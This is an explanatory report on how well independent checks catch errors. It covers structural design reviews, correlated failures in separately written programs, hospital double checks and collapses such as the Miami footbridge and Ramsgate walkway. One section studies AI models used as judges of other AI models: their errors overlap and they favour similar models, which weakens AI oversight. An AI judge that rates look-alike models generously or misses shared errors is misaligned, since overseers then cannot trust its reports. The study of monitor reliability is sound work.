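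Each further check also finds fewer errors than the one before. At an efficiency of 0.6, the first finds 60 percent of the original errors, the second 24 percent and the third under 10 percent, while the cost of each stays about the same. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which Andrzej Nowak added the cost of checking to a model of this type and found that the best number of checks was one or two. Stewart and Melchers reached a similar answer by simulating the design of a steel rafter. It took one to three checks, most often two, to make the rafter as reliable as one designed without errors. Checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability the most.

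The best amount of checking also depends on the consequences of failure. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989) uses a decision model of a steel rafter to weigh the cost of checks against the expected losses from failure. The best strategy was a thorough self-check followed by an overview check. Adding one independent design check was worthwhile only if failure would be catastrophic. This supports the principle behind the consequence classes in EN 1990, although the model sets a rather high threshold for a full independent check. The result comes from a simple component of an ordinary building, and the calculation includes the designer's insurance, so the answer may differ for a regulator who counts the losses of all the building's occupants.

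All of these results assume that the second checker's misses are independent of the first checker's. If the two tend to overlook the same errors, more will remain than the formula predicts. Nessim and Jordaan, in *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, replaced strict independence with a weaker assumption that allows for uncertainty about how good the checks are. Suppose a firm does not know whether its checks have an efficiency of 0.6 or 0.9 and considers both equally likely. After one check it should expect 25 percent of the errors to remain. After two it should expect 8.5 percent, the average of 16 and 1 percent. Squaring 25 percent would give only about 6 percent, because it ignores the fact that if the first check was poor, the second probably will be too.

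### Finding an error and fixing it

The repeated-check formula treats all errors alike and assumes that every error a checker finds gets corrected. An example in the Ship Structure Committee's review drops both assumptions. It follows the design of an offshore platform through reviews by a lead engineer, an engineering manager and finally the constructor. It gives separate numbers for clear mistakes and for errors of judgment, such as overconfidence in the strength of the seabed. The numbers are illustrative estimates based on expert judgment.

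| Type of error | Lead engineer detects it | Manager detects it | Constructor detects it | Correction succeeds after detection | Detected and corrected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake, severe | 45% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 87% |
| Clear mistake, minor | 20% | 65% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Error of judgment, severe | 20% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 38% |
| Error of judgment, minor | 5% | 30% | 1% | 20% | 7% |

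The last column is calculated from the others. For a severe clear mistake, the chance that all three reviewers miss it is 0.55 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 3 percent. Multiplying the remaining 97 percent by the 90 percent chance of a successful correction gives an 87 percent chance that the mistake is caught and corrected.

Reviewers are less likely to notice errors of judgment than simple slips, and the person responsible is more likely to defend the original choice. A designer who has written 10 in place of 100 will normally just correct it, but one who has relied on an optimistic theory of the seabed can argue that the reviewer's theory is no better, especially if a change would delay the project. A high checking efficiency is therefore of little use if the checker cannot make the designer act on the findings.

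In the example, 10 percent of foundation designs begin with an error, most often a minor error of judgment. The three reviews raise the share of designs without errors only from 90 to 92.2 percent, but they cut the share with a severe error roughly in half, from 2 percent to 1. Counting errors alone would therefore understate how much the reviews help prevent collapses.

### Why a small drop in errors can prevent many failures

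*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) reports the same pattern in a simulation comparing a designer's self-check with a check by a superior. The simulation covers the design of a concrete beam in a Dutch office building, both as a single beam and as part of a frame.

The simulation divides the design into small tasks, such as consulting a code, calculating a value and passing on a result. Each task has a probability of error that depends on how much thought it requires. A calculation goes wrong about 3 times in 100,000 if it is routine, but about 2 times in 100 if the engineer has to reason through an unfamiliar problem. For each task, the computer draws a random number. If the number is below the probability of error, the computer multiplies the correct result by a random factor and carries the wrong value into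 the next task. At the end, it compares the beam's strength with random loads and records whether the beam fails. The researchers repeated this thousands of times.

In the model, a check tests whether a result looks realistic. If a value falls outside certain limits, the designer or the superior sends it back, and the computer repeats that part of the design. After two unsuccessful attempts, the design continues with the wrong value.

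Without any check, 78 percent of the designs had the correct amount of reinforcement in the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85 percent, and a superior's check on top of that raised it to 89 percent. The share of designs with an error therefore fell from 15 to 11 percent when the superior took part, a reduction of about a quarter. The probability of failure fell much further:

| Designer | Check | Failures per 1,000, frame | Failures per 1,000, single beam |
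|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Self-check only | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Experienced | Self-check and superior | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Inexperienced | Self-check only | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Inexperienced | Self-check and superior | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The superior's check made failure roughly three to five times less likely because it removed the errors most likely to cause it. After the check, almost no designs had dangerously little top reinforcement, meaning less than about 1,000 square millimeters. Most of the remaining errors were smaller or made the beam stronger than necessary. As a simplified example, suppose 15 designs in 100 contain an error, but only 4 of these errors are large enough to threaten the beam. A superior who finds exactly those 4 leaves 11 designs with errors but almost no additional risk of collapse.

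With both checks in place, replacing an inexperienced designer with an experienced one raised the share of correct designs from 89 to 92 percent, nearly as large a gain as the superior had produced. But errors that left the beam with too little reinforcement were no less common, and the probability of failure hardly changed. De Haan and colleagues caution that they chose a fairly simple design that requires little engineering knowledge, and they expect different results from a more complicated one.

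The simulation models a superior's check as a test for unrealistic values, which will find large errors almost by definition, so it doesn't prove that superiors find large errors in practice. The Australian survey gives this assumption some support, since detailed checks found large errors more easily than small ones. The survey gives less support to modelling self-checks the same way, because real designers seemed to overlook their own large errors. If they did, the simulation may overstate how well self-checks work and understate what a second person adds.

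Other publications give different figures for the same comparison. Ren and colleagues report that supervision reduced the probability of failure by a factor of about 2.4, citing de Haan's master's thesis. But *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (de Haan, 2012) gives a range of 2.4 to 4.0 in its abstract, so the review used the low end. The 2014 figures are higher still. All the figures indicate that supervision makes failure less likely, but none is precise enough to use in setting a code.

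The failure probabilities are even less reliable. De Haan and colleagues describe their error rates as quite subjective and mostly drawn from the operation of equipment rather than from design. They say the results are useful only for comparing design processes. Comparing their 0.3 failures per 1,000 with the Eurocode target for an office building therefore doesn't show that real offices fall short.

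### Does a separate organization find more than a separate team?

The evidence that a second person helps catch errors is fairly good, but none of these studies measured how much that person's employer matters. Stewart and Melchers compared self-checks with detailed and overview checks, and de Haan and colleagues added a check by a superior to a self-check. Hanson's engineers recalled mistakes that another person had found, but he did not sort those people by employer. The participants in Savoie and Frey's experiment all worked for the same company.

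*Measures for structural safety* (Van de Loo, 2022) comes closest to comparing how many errors each kind of check catches. It simulates self-checks, third-party checks and construction checks on falsework, the temporary structure that supports a building during construction. Such a model can show when in a project a check would be most useful, but it does not measure how many errors outside firms find in practice compared with teams inside the designer's firm.

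There are reasons to expect a difference, but they do not all favor the outside firm. The Ship Structure Committee describes work by Essunger and Östlund, who found that external control depends less on working conditions and on the financial result of the job. Internal checkers, however, often know the work better and know which problems to expect. An outside checker may therefore be more willing to report a fault but less likely to recognize it. Which effect matters more could easily differ between a routine office block and an unusual bridge that only the designer's firm knows well.

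Evidence is scarce partly because researchers have neglected the subject. In 1986, Niels Lind concluded that there was virtually no objective data on the effectiveness of measures against human error. Stewart and Melchers observe that researchers have paid very little attention to the process of structural design, and that much of the existing work comes from Australia. Real projects are also hard to use for experiments, because no client will pay for a bridge with deliberate mistakes in it.

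A survey with planted errors would avoid that problem. Researchers could give the same flawed calculations to teams inside the firm that produced them and to teams at other firms, with equal time, documents and experience, and count the errors each group found. They would need to plant omissions and doubtful judgments as well as wrong numbers, since any advantage outsiders have may well be in catching the first two. Until someone does this, the requirement for a separate organization rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on what investigators have learned from collapses.

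## When does a second checker miss the same error?

A second checker adds little if it overlooks the same errors as the first. This happens more often than it would by chance, even when the two never meet. Some errors are hard for almost anyone to spot, and checkers who share a method, an assumption or a source of information tend to miss the same ones. An error that both overlook for such a reason is a shared miss. Experiments with programmers and AI models have found strong overlaps between the errors of people or models from different organizations, so using a checker from a different organization is a poor guarantee against shared misses.

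### Putting a number on the overlap

The formula for repeated checks assumes that the misses are independent. A more general version needs one extra number. Suppose the first checker misses a share m<sub>1</sub> of the errors and the second a share m<sub>2</sub>. Give each checker a score of 1 for an error they miss and 0 for an error they find. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss the error, so the average product over all errors is the joint miss rate. By a standard rule of statistics, this average equals the product of the two separate averages plus the covariance, which is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Therefore

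P(both miss) = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(m<sub>1</sub>(1 − m<sub>1</sub>)m<sub>2</sub>(1 − m<sub>2</sub>))

If each checker misses 30 percent of the errors, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The middle row is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. The second checker still finds 70 percent of all errors in the design, but only 35 percent of the errors that matter, the ones the first checker missed.

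A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. Suppose one engineer has checked a design and missed 30 percent of the errors. The firm could hire an outside company that misses only 20 percent but uses the same software and summary of the ground survey. Or it could ask a colleague who misses 30 percent but works by hand from the original borehole records. If the correlation ρ is 0.6 for the outside company and 0.1 for the colleague, 17 percent of the errors get past both checks with the company and 11 percent with the colleague. These correlations are invented, since the studies of structural checking did not measure any, but they show how a separate organization using the same method can add less than a colleague using a different one.

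Checkers' misses can also be correlated when they share no software or documents. Suppose half of the errors in a design are easy, so that any checker misses 10 percent of them, and half are hard, so that any checker misses 50 percent. Each checker misses 30 percent overall. Two checkers who work in complete isolation will both miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 25 percent of the hard ones. That is 13 percent overall, instead of the 9 percent expected if their misses were independent, and corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2. Having the second checker use a different method helps most here, because an error that is hard to see in a computer model may be obvious in a hand calculation.

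### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Researchers can test whether checks fail independently more cleanly in software than in structural design, because they can run many programs on the same inputs and count every failure. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. By the mid-1980s Airbus was already using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. N-version programming should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

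*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine worked alone from the same specification for part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. Each wrote a program that examined radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the set was different for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran the 27 resulting programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

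Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that independent programs with the same failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs.

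In some pairs of programs, one failed on almost every input where the other failed. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of those and 613 others. Chance would have produced an overlap of less than one input. The correlation between the two programs' failures is about 0.59, although their programmers studied some 3,000 miles apart. If the California program had been used to check the Virginia one, it would not have given a fully correct answer on any input where the Virginia program was wrong.

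About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and these tended to be subtler than the others. Four of the student programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. Several others, testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that neither mistake came from the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were strikingly similar.

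Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students sharply criticized the result. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and pointed to their own experiment with six programs, which had uncovered 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults in the 27 programs early.

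In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested the six programs for independence. Counting identical faults does not test it, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The reply is one side's account, but it cites stronger evidence from a NASA group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

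A second version can still be useful. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such a system may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, and they limited this conclusion to the program they had studied. The gap between actual and predicted reliability matters most when the required failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, so a regulator who requires no more than one failure in a billion hours would have to assume that the versions fail independently.

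AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, have made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 AI models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was that many programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Programs written by different companies' agents in different languages often failed on the same inputs.

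Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three 131 times. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting gave much less protection when several programmers shared a misunderstanding. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, hardly fewer than the 429 failures at the 95th percentile of single programs.

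### Telling the second checker what to expect

Hospitals have tried to control what the second checker knows. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, each nurse compares the drug with the prescription without hearing the other's result. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to look for, for example by asking, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The second nurse then expects to see morphine, and may read "morphine" on a label for a different drug. CG 300's ban on exchanging calculation sheets guards against the same effect.

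The evidence for double-checking is weaker than its wide use suggests. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the British consultancy Human Reliability, summarizes the main studies. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer medication errors, or less harm, than a single check. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses on children's wards, who followed the double-checking rule more than 90 percent of the time but checked independently in only about 1 percent of administrations. Where double-checking was mandatory, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors.

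That result is mostly about primed checks, because the study included too few independent ones to show much about whether independence would have helped. The case for independent checks in hospitals still depends largely on what psychologists know about expectation. When nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it, errors were slightly but significantly less common. Perhaps they paid more attention to checks they had chosen to do, or nurses who ask for extra checks are more careful anyway.

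Adding a second checker can also make the first one miss more errors. Human Reliability describes a company that responded to repeated errors by adding checks until it had seven, though the writer admits the story may be exaggerated. All seven people checked at the same time, and each probably assumed that another was doing it properly. In the formula, both miss rates and the correlation rise. A 2023 review of nine studies outside healthcare found no evidence that two people detected more errors than one, though most of the studies were small and used students. Human Reliability used an AI model for some of its summaries and had to remove an invented reference from an earlier version of its article, so details that come only from the article deserve some caution.

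### AI models that check other AI models

Developers now often ask one language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to grade the answers of another. They call the grader a judge, and some use panels of judges from different companies, hoping the errors will cancel out. This makes it possible to measure how much a checker's organization matters, which nobody has measured for structural engineers.

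Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model judges another's answers, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason.

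Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether language models acting as judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured each model's similarity to a judge separately, by how much their mistakes on multiple-choice versions of the questions overlapped beyond chance. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a more capable model from Meta 67 percent. Across 130 models,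 the more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

These overlaps greatly reduce the value of a panel. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they supply about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average ρ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges with that correlation are worth 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the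 correlation was just as high on a task with clear answers.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 and pairs from different families 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to label products for online shops, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

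The errors of more recent models overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These leading models' errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of much weaker models that anyone can download and run.

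Rough figures from that study, put into the joint-miss formula, suggest that a weak model would catch more of a leading model's errors than another leading model would. If the first judge is a leading model that is wrong 8 percent of the time, a second leading model with the same error rate would share its errors on 4.8 percent of the items. A weak model that is wrong 34 percent of the time would share them on only 3.6 percent. But the weak model would also disagree on about 30 percent of the items where the first judge was right, compared with 3 percent for the strong one, and somebody would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms. In a simple majority vote, the three leading models alone were right 93.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a mixed panel of 11, at 91.5 percent.

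All these tests used short questions or comparisons with a known answer. Reviewing a long safety report is a different task, and the correlations there could be higher or lower.

### Independence without competence

The formula counts only missed errors, so it leaves out the false alarms. A low correlation between checkers' misses is valuable only if the second checker can tell good work from bad. A checker who accepted or rejected each piece of work by flipping a coin would have misses unrelated to anyone else's, and would cut a first checker's miss rate of 30 percent to a joint rate of 15 percent, but would also reject half of all the sound work.

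Current models can barely judge some kinds of AI safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

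Baig and colleagues compared each preference with the scores of researchers from a different discussion pair, so the human figure was not inflated by partners who had just talked each other into agreement. Their test still measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded, so a mistaken belief common among safety researchers would count as good judgment.

With only 92 comparisons, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A commenter on the *TASTE* (2026) post on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had not had much chance to think either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance at judging proposals. Two models near chance may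 often disagree, but their disagreements would provide little evidence of which proposal is better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a proof by machine comes close to the ideal of a second check that uses a different method from the first. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the proof is written in a formal language that makes every step explicit, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. A human reader may skip a step that looks familiar or trust a famous author, but the core program checks every step the same way, whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

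For mistakes in the derivation, the second checker's miss rate is therefore close to zero. Both terms of the joint-miss formula are then also close to zero, whatever the author tends to overlook. But the program checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which somebody had to write. If that statement doesn't express what the author meant, the program's miss rate for that mistake is 1, and the joint miss rate equals the author's own.

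Suppose a programmer tries to show that a sorting program works by proving that its output is in ascending order. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list also meets this requirement. The proof would be valid, but the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Likewise, a proof that a bridge can carry 180 kilonewtons per meter doesn't show that the bridge is safe if the road surface and barriers bring the load to 200.

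In a subtler example, four of the 1986 programs relied on the equivalence, in exact arithmetic, between comparing two angles from 0 to 180 degrees and comparing their cosines. A proof assistant would accept a proof of this equivalence, but the programs failed because computers round. A useful proof would have had to account for rounding too. The 2026 experiment had a related problem with wording. Its specification left unclear how to measure certain angles, and Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures to programs based on a different reading from the reference program's. A proof based on the same reading as those programs would have certified them.

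People still have to check the formal statement, its definitions and its assumptions. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so a reviewer can give them the time that line-by-line checking would have taken. But if the author first explains what the statement is supposed to mean, that can prime the reviewer to read it that way. It is safer for the reviewer to write down the requirement from the original problem before reading the author's version, and then compare the two.

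## What do collapses show about outside checks?

Investigations of collapses show how outside checks fail. The reviewer of a Florida footbridge's design lacked the required qualification and did not analyze the connection that broke. The certifier of a ferry walkway in Ramsgate made the same mistake as the designers. Investigators of a fatal roof collapse in Bavaria found no evidence that the required check had taken place. Collapses reveal little about how often outside checks succeed, because mistakes that checkers catch on paper are rarely recorded.

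### What failure surveys record

The best-known survey, Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), covers 800 cases of damage to structures. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse report in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* that insurance companies supplied the cases, but Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) say in *Design of safe timber structures* only that the cases came from different sources. If most did come from insurers, the survey leans toward damage that led to a claim and away from mistakes that a colleague corrected before construction, which would have cost an insurer nothing.

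According to Terwel and colleagues, Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective control could have prevented many of the failures. They made that judgment in hindsight. An investigator who knows which beam broke can go straight to its calculations, but a checker has to search hundreds of pages without knowing where an error might be. The conclusion therefore means only that someone could have found the errors, not that an ordinary check would have.

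The survey is more useful for deciding what a check should cover. For 723 of the cases, Matousek and Schneider recorded how the people involved had treated the influence that set off the damage, such as a load or a soil condition. Frühwald and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Treatment of the influence | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Not considered | 26% |
| Considered incorrectly | 26% |
| Considered insufficiently | 16% |
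| Considered, but risk accepted | 22% |
| Unknown | 10% |

About a quarter of the cases thus involved an omission, the type of error that checkers in the Australian surveys found least often. In another 22 percent, somebody had seen the danger and accepted it. A checker could have objected to that decision but would have had no mistake to correct.

Among 295 cases with errors in planning or design, 34 percent of the errors concerned the basic concept, 34 percent the structural analysis, and 19 percent the drawings and specifications. A check limited to the calculations would have missed the conceptual errors. Under the British highway rules, the best time to question the concept is at the approval in principle.

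A survey by Walker, which Frühwald and colleagues also summarize, shows the limits of checking arithmetic even more clearly. Serious mistakes in calculations and drawings were the prime cause of only 7 percent of the failures, while an inadequate understanding of the loads, or of how the structure or its connections would behave, was the prime cause of 43 percent. A checker who accepts the designer's loads and model can help prevent the first kind of failure but has little chance of preventing the second.

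### How the source of the data changes the answer

Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections of failures and mistakes. The first came from articles in the construction newspaper *Cobouw*, the second from a confidential reporting system and the third from arbitration awards in building disputes.

| | Newspaper | Confidential reports | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
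| Cases without damage | Under 10% | 84% | Under 10% |
| Discovered during construction | 21% | 50% | 25% |
| Main cause in the design phase | 15% | 61% | 26% |
| Main cause in the construction phase | 30% | 31% | 30% |

Design appears to cause far fewer problems than construction in the newspaper cases, but the confidential reports show the opposite. The difference arises largely because newspapers and arbitrators have little reason to deal with a design error that somebody fixed before it did damage.

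The confidential reports are the closest thing to a record of what outside checkers catch, since local building control officers submitted nearly 70 percent of them. But reporting was voluntary, so the number of reports depends on officers' willingness to report as well as how many errors they found. Problems with reinforcement made up 38 percent of the cases, which Terwel and colleagues attribute to the officers' tendency to focus on reinforcement.

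The three collections contain 741 cases from more than 20 years. The Dutch building industry makes an estimated 20,000 mistakes a year, so the collections hold roughly one case for every 500 mistakes. Many of the other mistakes never led to a failure.

An older North American survey, *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979), analyzed 275 errors reported by consulting engineers and government agencies. About three-quarters of them came to light through 39 collapses and 172 cases of cracking, leakage, settlement or other distress. In contrast, 84 percent of the Dutch confidential reports involved no damage, but because the two surveys collected different things, this does not show that Dutch checkers were much better at catching errors early.

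### The Florida footbridge

On March 15, 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had made a mistake in designing the joint between a diagonal member and the deck. It underestimated the force pushing the joint along the deck and overestimated the joint's resistance.

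Florida required another firm to review the design independently, and FIGG hired Louis Berger to do it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, found that Louis Berger lacked the state's qualification for such complex concrete bridges. Louis Berger had first proposed to do the review for $110,000 in ten weeks, but the two firms settled on $61,000 and seven weeks.

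Louis Berger analyzed the finished bridge but not the connections between its members or the stages of construction. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analyzing both, but the agreed budget and time did not allow for it. The bridge broke at a connection and collapsed during construction. The Safety Board blamed the collapse mainly on FIGG's calculation errors and named the inadequate review as a contributing cause.

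The reviewer belonged to a separate organization, so the review met the requirement for organizational independence, but it fell short in competence, at least by the state's own standard, and in scope. The reduced scope probably mattered more, because even an excellent engineer cannot find an error in a connection that the review leaves out. A certificate listing the analyses the reviewer had performed would have made the omission easier to see.

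Workers had noticed large cracks near the connection before the collapse. FIGG's engineers judged that the cracks posed no safety concern and had the crew tighten steel rods inside the diagonal member. Nobody outside the firm reviewed this plan, and the bridge fell while the crew was carrying it out. The original review could not have covered a repair proposed later. A rule that requires an outside check of a complex design therefore also needs to cover major changes to it, especially those made under pressure.

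### The Ramsgate walkway

In September 1994, a passenger walkway at the port of Ramsgate in England collapsed about four months after it opened, killing six people. The walkway connected the shore to a floating pontoon, so its supports had to withstand constant movement. A weld in one of the supports failed from metal fatigue, the gradual growth of cracks under repeated loading.

Swedish firms had designed and built the walkway, and Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and other structures, had approved the design. The designers and the certifier both misjudged how the supports would carry the load. In 1997, a court fined the Swedish firms, Lloyd's Register, and the port's operator, which had relied on the others' expertise.

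A simpler structure shows how a second set of calculations can fail to catch such a mistake. Suppose a stiff platform weighing 40 kilonewtons stands on four feet, one at each corner. If the feet share the weight equally, each carries 10 kilonewtons. If the ground shifts slightly and one foot lifts, two diagonally opposite feet carry 20 kilonewtons each. Two engineers who both assume equal sharing will get 10, and their agreement will make the wrong number look more reliable.

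The certifier at Ramsgate was a separate organization with a strong reputation, but it misunderstood the supports in the same way the designers did. Its method and assumptions were not independent of theirs. The failure was also partly one of competence, since a good checker should ask how a structure attached to a floating pontoon will move. Instructing the certifier to work out how the walkway would move before looking at the design calculations would have addressed the shared mistake more directly than adding a third organization that followed the same approach.

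### The Bad Reichenhall ice rink

The roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Bavaria, collapsed under snow on January 2, 2006, killing 15 people. Its main supports were timber box girders 2.87 meters deep. According to Frühwald and colleagues, the glue in the girders was not durable enough for humid conditions, frequent roof leaks had made the problem worse, and the structural calculations contained errors.

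German building procedure required a check of those calculations, but investigators found no checked version. The outside check probably never happened, although the hall was more than 30 years old and the document may have been lost. The collapse is therefore poor evidence about how well German checking engineers work. It shows that a requirement can fail if the authority lets a project go ahead without proof that someone has met it. The British highway rules are meant to prevent this by barring construction until the authority has accepted the check certificate.

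A competent checker could have found the errors in the calculations and might have questioned the choice of glue. But the leaks began years after the hall opened, too late for the checker to find them, so the owner also needed regular inspections by someone who understood what moisture would do to the glue.

A design check could have done even less to prevent the collapse of an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, in 2003. Four main roof trusses fell two weeks after the hall opened, under about a quarter of the snow load in the Finnish code. Frühwald and colleagues report that the failure began in a joint with only 7 of its 33 dowels in place. Only an inspection of the joint, in the factory or on site, could have revealed the missing dowels.

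### Changes and misplaced trust

A design can also change after its check. Terwel and colleagues describe an apartment building in Maastricht where five balconies collapsed in 2003, months after completion, killing two people. A designer had moved the supporting columns toward the edge of the balconies for aesthetic reasons, which added a small concrete ridge under each column. Later, to save money, the builders made the lowest slab thinner. Cracks appeared, and the builders added a steel support, but the ridge still broke.

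A criminal court fined the engineer responsible for the structure €22,500, because nobody had adequately checked the ridge details and the engineer had not investigated further after the cracks appeared. Each change may have looked small to the person who made it, but the combination was dangerous, and a check of the original drawings would not have covered it. Changes helped cause 19 percent of the failures in the Dutch arbitration cases, so a rule about when to repeat a check may matter as much as one about who does the first check.

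Familiarity can weaken checks too. In 2011, the roof of an extension to FC Twente's football stadium collapsed during construction, killing two people. It was already carrying workers, stacked roof sheets and a video screen, although essential parts of its frame were missing. The firms involved had successfully built an earlier extension together, and the Dutch Safety Board found that unjustified trust had led to too little coordination and control. The companies were legally separate, but each had stopped looking closely at what the others were doing.

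The investigations of Maastricht and Twente don't show how common these problems are on successful projects. Terwel and colleagues make this point about all the underlying factors in their databases. Time pressure, for instance, appears in many accounts of failure, but it may be just as common on projects where nothing goes wrong.

### New concerns in Britain

Confidence in existing checks has weakened in Britain in recent years. In *Hidden defects are testing faith in Britain's buildings*, Chevin (2025) cites recent defects and near misses to argue for stronger oversight, better checks of competence and more respect for engineering judgment. In *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, Lawrence (2023), a director at the engineering firm Arup, writes that confidential reports and legal claims suggest design errors are increasing around the world. Lawrence links this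 partly to rapid changes in how engineers design, build and reuse structures.

A rise in reports and claims fits this explanation, but it would also occur if engineers became more willing to report errors or owners more willing to sue. Stronger oversight and better competence checks are different remedies. In the Florida case, the state already required an outside reviewer, and a second reviewer with the same gaps in qualifications and scope would have added little.

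British engineers can share such cases through CROSS, a confidential reporting system backed by the main professional institutions. It publishes short accounts of failures and near misses and tries not to assign blame. Duckenfield (2016), in *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland*, explains that confidentiality matters because no engineer wants to admit an error that looks obvious in hindsight. Duckenfield collected 32 Irish cases, partly through interviews with senior engineers. Contractors caused about 60 percent of them, but designers caused the three with the worst potential consequences, at a large curved bridge, a school staircase and a building on piles in contaminated ground.

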